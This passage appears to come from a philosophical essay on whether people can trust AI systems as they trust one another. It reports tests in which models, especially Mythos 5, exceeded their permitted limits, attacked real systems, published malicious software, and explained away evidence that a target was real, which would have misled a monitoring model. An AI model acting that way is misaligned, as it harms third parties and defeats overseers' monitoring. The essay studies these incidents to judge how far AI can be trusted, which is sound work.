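Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are as transparent as people, but denies that this is transparent enough, because of what the hidden part might contain. Hidden processes in people evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, whereas AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes. A judge may be prejudiced without knowing it, but no judge will decide to turn the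 universe into paper clips, the stock example of an AI system carrying out an instruction disastrously. Hill also has a more ordinary worry, that AI systems may discriminate in new ways nobody knows to look for.

Hill overstates his case when he calls the hidden processes in people "safe", since they have helped to start wars. His argument needs only the weaker claim that people know roughly what other people are capable of. He adds that if new kinds of human beings appeared and changed as fast as AI does, we should be wary of them too. So he applies the same standard to both and gets different answers, just as a bank that asks every borrower for five years of accounts will turn away a new firm.

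Another reply is that engineers can use a deeper explanation of a machine. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max had pushed the nose down. If we explain this the way we explain a person's actions, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. An engineer needs to know that the system depended heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Engineers can redesign a control system after a failure, which nobody can do with a judge after a bad ruling, so it makes sense to ask for explanations that would help them.

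A false report about a past choice can also become a good guide to later choices. In follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs, participants tended to choose the face they had defended by mistake rather than the one they had originally picked. In another study, researchers secretly reversed people's answers about a policy. Many participants accepted the reversed answer as their own, and the change could last at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for the reversed answer.

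When one program explains another's decisions, the explanation has no such effect on the program it describes. A language model that explains itself is an intermediate case, because its stated reason stays in the conversation and can influence its next answer, but a new conversation usually starts without that reason.

### Signs that training can copy

These replies concern explanations, but a more general objection to the argument is that a sign is evidence of a trait only if something connects the two. Some critics think evolution created this connection in people. Most people get nervous when they lie, and humans may have evolved to notice this in one another. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, and developers train them on human approval, which rewards them for seeming trustworthy.

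The critics probably overrate how well people read each other, since people trying to tell lies from truths are right only about 54% of the time. But they are right that a sign of trustworthiness in people can be less useful for judging machines. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, imagines a driver whose car breaks down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile, and another offers the same help in a flat voice. Most drivers would prefer the first, and Masotti thinks they would have some reason to, because people who show compassion usually feel it and want to help. He thinks guilt works similarly, since a friend who apologises for gossiping and looks ashamed seems less likely to do it again. A chatbot reliably responds to a sad story with compassion and to a complaint with an apology, so neither response helps a user tell a good chatbot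 from a bad one.

In the earlier example, where 800 of 1,000 parties were trustworthy, a frank answer raised the chance that a party was trustworthy from 80% to 92%. If training makes untrustworthy AI systems sound frank 90% of the time, as often as trustworthy ones do, the likelihood ratio falls to one and the chance stays at 80%.

A sign of trustworthiness can even become slight evidence against it. If training makes 99% of the untrustworthy systems sound frank while the trustworthy ones stay at 90%, the ratio falls to about 0.91, and a frank answer lowers the chance that a system is trustworthy from 80% to about 78%. This could happen with a sign such as agreeableness, because an honest system sometimes has to disagree. The starting figure of 80% is also invented. People have some idea of how many strangers would return a lost wallet, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI systems.

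### When training for the sign produces the trait

Training can sometimes produce the trait along with the sign, depending partly on how easily a system can produce the sign without having the trait. A system trained to multiply long numbers and tested on numbers it has never seen can hardly succeed without learning to multiply, but a system can learn to sound sorry just by learning the right words.

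Honesty about mistakes is somewhere in between. If raters reward every confession, a system may learn to confess to mistakes it never made. If they reward only confessions of real mistakes, including some the system could easily have hidden, it is more likely to earn the reward by actually owning up. It might still learn to own up only when somebody seems to be checking.

One way to find out is to test a system in situations its training didn't cover. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on what it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Models given more training aimed at good conduct did this less in a test excluded from their training. This suggests that they learned something broader than the right responses to familiar examples.

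The improvement was incomplete. Anthropic also built a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%, though Anthropic was unsure how far these results apply to real situations.

Training of this kind can make trust more reasonable while leaving frankness useless as a sign of trustworthiness. Suppose that in the earlier example, training makes half of the 200 untrustworthy systems trustworthy and only teaches the other half to sound frank. There are now 900 trustworthy systems, of which 810 sound frank, and 100 untrustworthy ones, of which 90 do. Users are safer because more systems are trustworthy, but a system has a 90% chance of being trustworthy whether or not it sounds frank.

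### Understanding others by analogy

People also understand one another partly by comparing others with themselves. A woman who snaps at her children when she is tired can guess why her neighbour snaps at his. She can't see his tiredness, but he has the same kind of body and brain, and much the same need for sleep. The comparison is weaker with an AI system, which has a different origin and construction.

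In a statistics blog post, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Jessica (2026) criticises people who defend talk of AI "reasoning" by pointing out that humans also misreport their thoughts. She argues that two reports may both be imperfect without coming from similar processes. She adds that people learned what reasoning or wanting is partly by noticing, in themselves, the difference between really doing it and going through the motions, and that they assume other people have experienced this difference too. She doesn't object to using such words for machines when they are helpful, but thinks people should remember where the words came from.

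A similar dispute arose over intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they judged models as people judge each other, by increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that this symmetry between people and models was "fictitious". He argued that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but people built language models and know that they work by predicting text, which explains what they do without assuming that they understand or are intelligent.

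Vannacci's argument proves less than it seems to. We can know that a model predicts text without knowing which text it will predict, just as we can know that brain cells exchange signals without knowing what a colleague will decide. Anthropic knew how it had trained Mythos 5 but did not foresee how the model would behave. Evidence of intelligence is also mostly evidence of ability. The comparison with people is most secure for ability, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but an intelligent adviser may still be dishonest.

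There is some direct evidence that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet cause an image-recognition system that usually does well to mislabel it completely. The system's good performance on ordinary pictures was therefore a poor guide to its performance on unusual ones, though this might only mean that such systems see differently from people, which wouldn't reveal much about how they reason.

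A defender of the analogy can reply that language models learned from human writing and often behave like humans, even in some of their faults. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes evidence of motivated reasoning, a common human failing, which was more frequent in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

The reply that people are black boxes too justifies using human behaviour as a first guess about a model's. Someone who knows that an attack would harm a stranger and that they have no permission for it will usually not go ahead, and one might expect the same of a model. This guess was partly right for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during one of Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less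 often. The same guess was badly wrong in the UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5. A user who knows only that both models write like people can't tell which one will behave as a person would.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

Even if the signs were good evidence, some philosophers would say they justify relying on AI but not trusting it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, describes five conditions for trust between people. The truster is confident that the other person will do something, believes that person is competent to do it, is vulnerable if it goes wrong, may feel betrayed if it does, and expects the other to act from a suitable motive. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two.

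He illustrates the difference with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal trouble. They can rely on him without trusting him. Ryan also discusses an example by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot driver that refuses to run a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that accusing the robot of betraying him would be unfair because its programming left it no choice.

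According to Ryan, the missing motive could be either goodwill or a commitment the trusted party can answer for. He argues that AI lacks goodwill because nothing matters to it, and lacks such a commitment because nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. He was writing about AI built for specific tasks, with emotional responses programmed in advance. That description doesn't fit modern language models, which learn their responses and can do many kinds of work. But a model can learn to sound caring without caring, and blaming a chatbot is still no substitute for blaming its maker.

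Ryan also has a practical worry about a proposal from an expert group advising the European Commission that AI itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He thinks this gives companies an excuse to avoid responsibility for what their systems do. Some philosophers argue that it is unfair to blame developers for the actions of a system that learns and that nobody fully controls. Ryan answers that a carmaker can't avoid responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decisions.

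Ryan discusses two proposals from other philosophers who accept trust in AI. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that users can have a kind of "quasi-trust" in a machine that appears to them as a social partner, whatever the machine is really like. Ryan considers this trust misplaced. Jeff Buechner and Tavani point out that people trust networks such as airlines and auction sites without knowing who belongs to them, and that these networks may include machines. Ryan replies that someone who buys on eBay trusts the company but only relies on its software.

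A third possibility, which Masotti describes without endorsing, is that trust requires shared values, so people can trust a system if it is reliable because it shares their relevant values. Masotti thinks most current systems fail this test, partly because companies design them to make money from subscriptions, but that future ones might pass. Pope's pluralist view of trust is even more permissive.

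Ryan's conclusion weakens the original argument less than it may seem to, because a defender of that argument can replace "trust" with "rely on" and argue that people may rely on AI systems that show the right signs. The objection that training can copy these signs applies equally to this version.

Whether an AI system has motives affects what evidence its user needs. A friend who cares about someone will probably try to help even in a situation new to both of them, because her concern isn't limited to familiar problems. If a system has nothing like a motive, good conduct in one kind of task is less reason to expect it in another, and its user needs evidence about each. If training can produce a stable disposition to help, that disposition might give users a reason to expect help with unfamiliar tasks, as a friend's concern does.

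### Running the same moment again

Calling both people and AI systems black boxes also leaves out that researchers can test an AI system in ways they can't test a person. They can restore a model to the same point in a task and run it hundreds of times, whereas a doctor asked to repeat her advice remembers giving it before. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the runs differ, and researchers can count how often each result occurs.

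A single run can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, an unreleased model broke into other organisations' systems, realised that they were real, and stopped. That run alone might have suggested that the model was cautious once it knew the facts. But when Anthropic replayed the episode, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the good result may have been luck. Replays can also show that bad behaviour was not just chance. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started its attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the AI Security Institute's incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

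With a model, researchers can then routinely change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. Nisbett and Wilson could show that a stocking's position affected shoppers in general, but they couldn't find out whether a particular shopper would have chosen the same pair if it had been at the other end of the table.

Anthropic used it to investigate the most serious of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. If it was acting on that belief, better evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. Clearer evidence had little effect on what the model did, although it wrote more often that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

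In another check, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise the evidence as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but did so badly when the right answer would have interfered with its task. A court can't run this check on an accountant who stood to gain from a suspicious invoice, because it can't show the invoice to a copy of her who had nothing to gain.

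Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model while it works. In this case, the method gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Reading the model's written reasoning was sometimes counterproductive. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, itself an AI model, would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated.

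Most users can't do any of this, but they can do a rough version. Someone who wants to know whether mentioning his brother-in-law's opinion affected a chatbot's advice can start a new conversation, with memory switched off, and ask again without mentioning it. He should try each version several times, since a single difference may be chance. If the advice changes consistently, he has evidence of an influence that the chatbot's own explanation might have left out.

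### What a clean search leaves open

These methods are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful goal, and a search finds 60 of them with no false alarms. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 still have a harmful goal, so passing lowers a model's chance of having one from 10% to about 4%. If the search finds only five of the 100, passing lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Nobody knows how good the search actually is. Researchers can plant goals in models and count how many the search finds, but a goal that arises by accident may be harder to spot.

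AISI says testing whether a model will misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is useful evidence about how the models behave in this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about what they would do elsewhere.

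A model that behaves well in 300 replays of one situation may still misbehave in another that nobody thought to create. Anthropic had audited its models before release and got no warning of behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise where the evidence was mixed about whether the targets were real and there was no solution within the permitted limits.

Even a search for something that has already happened can miss it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests for cases in which a model had attacked real systems, and found three. It later realised that the search had missed some tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.
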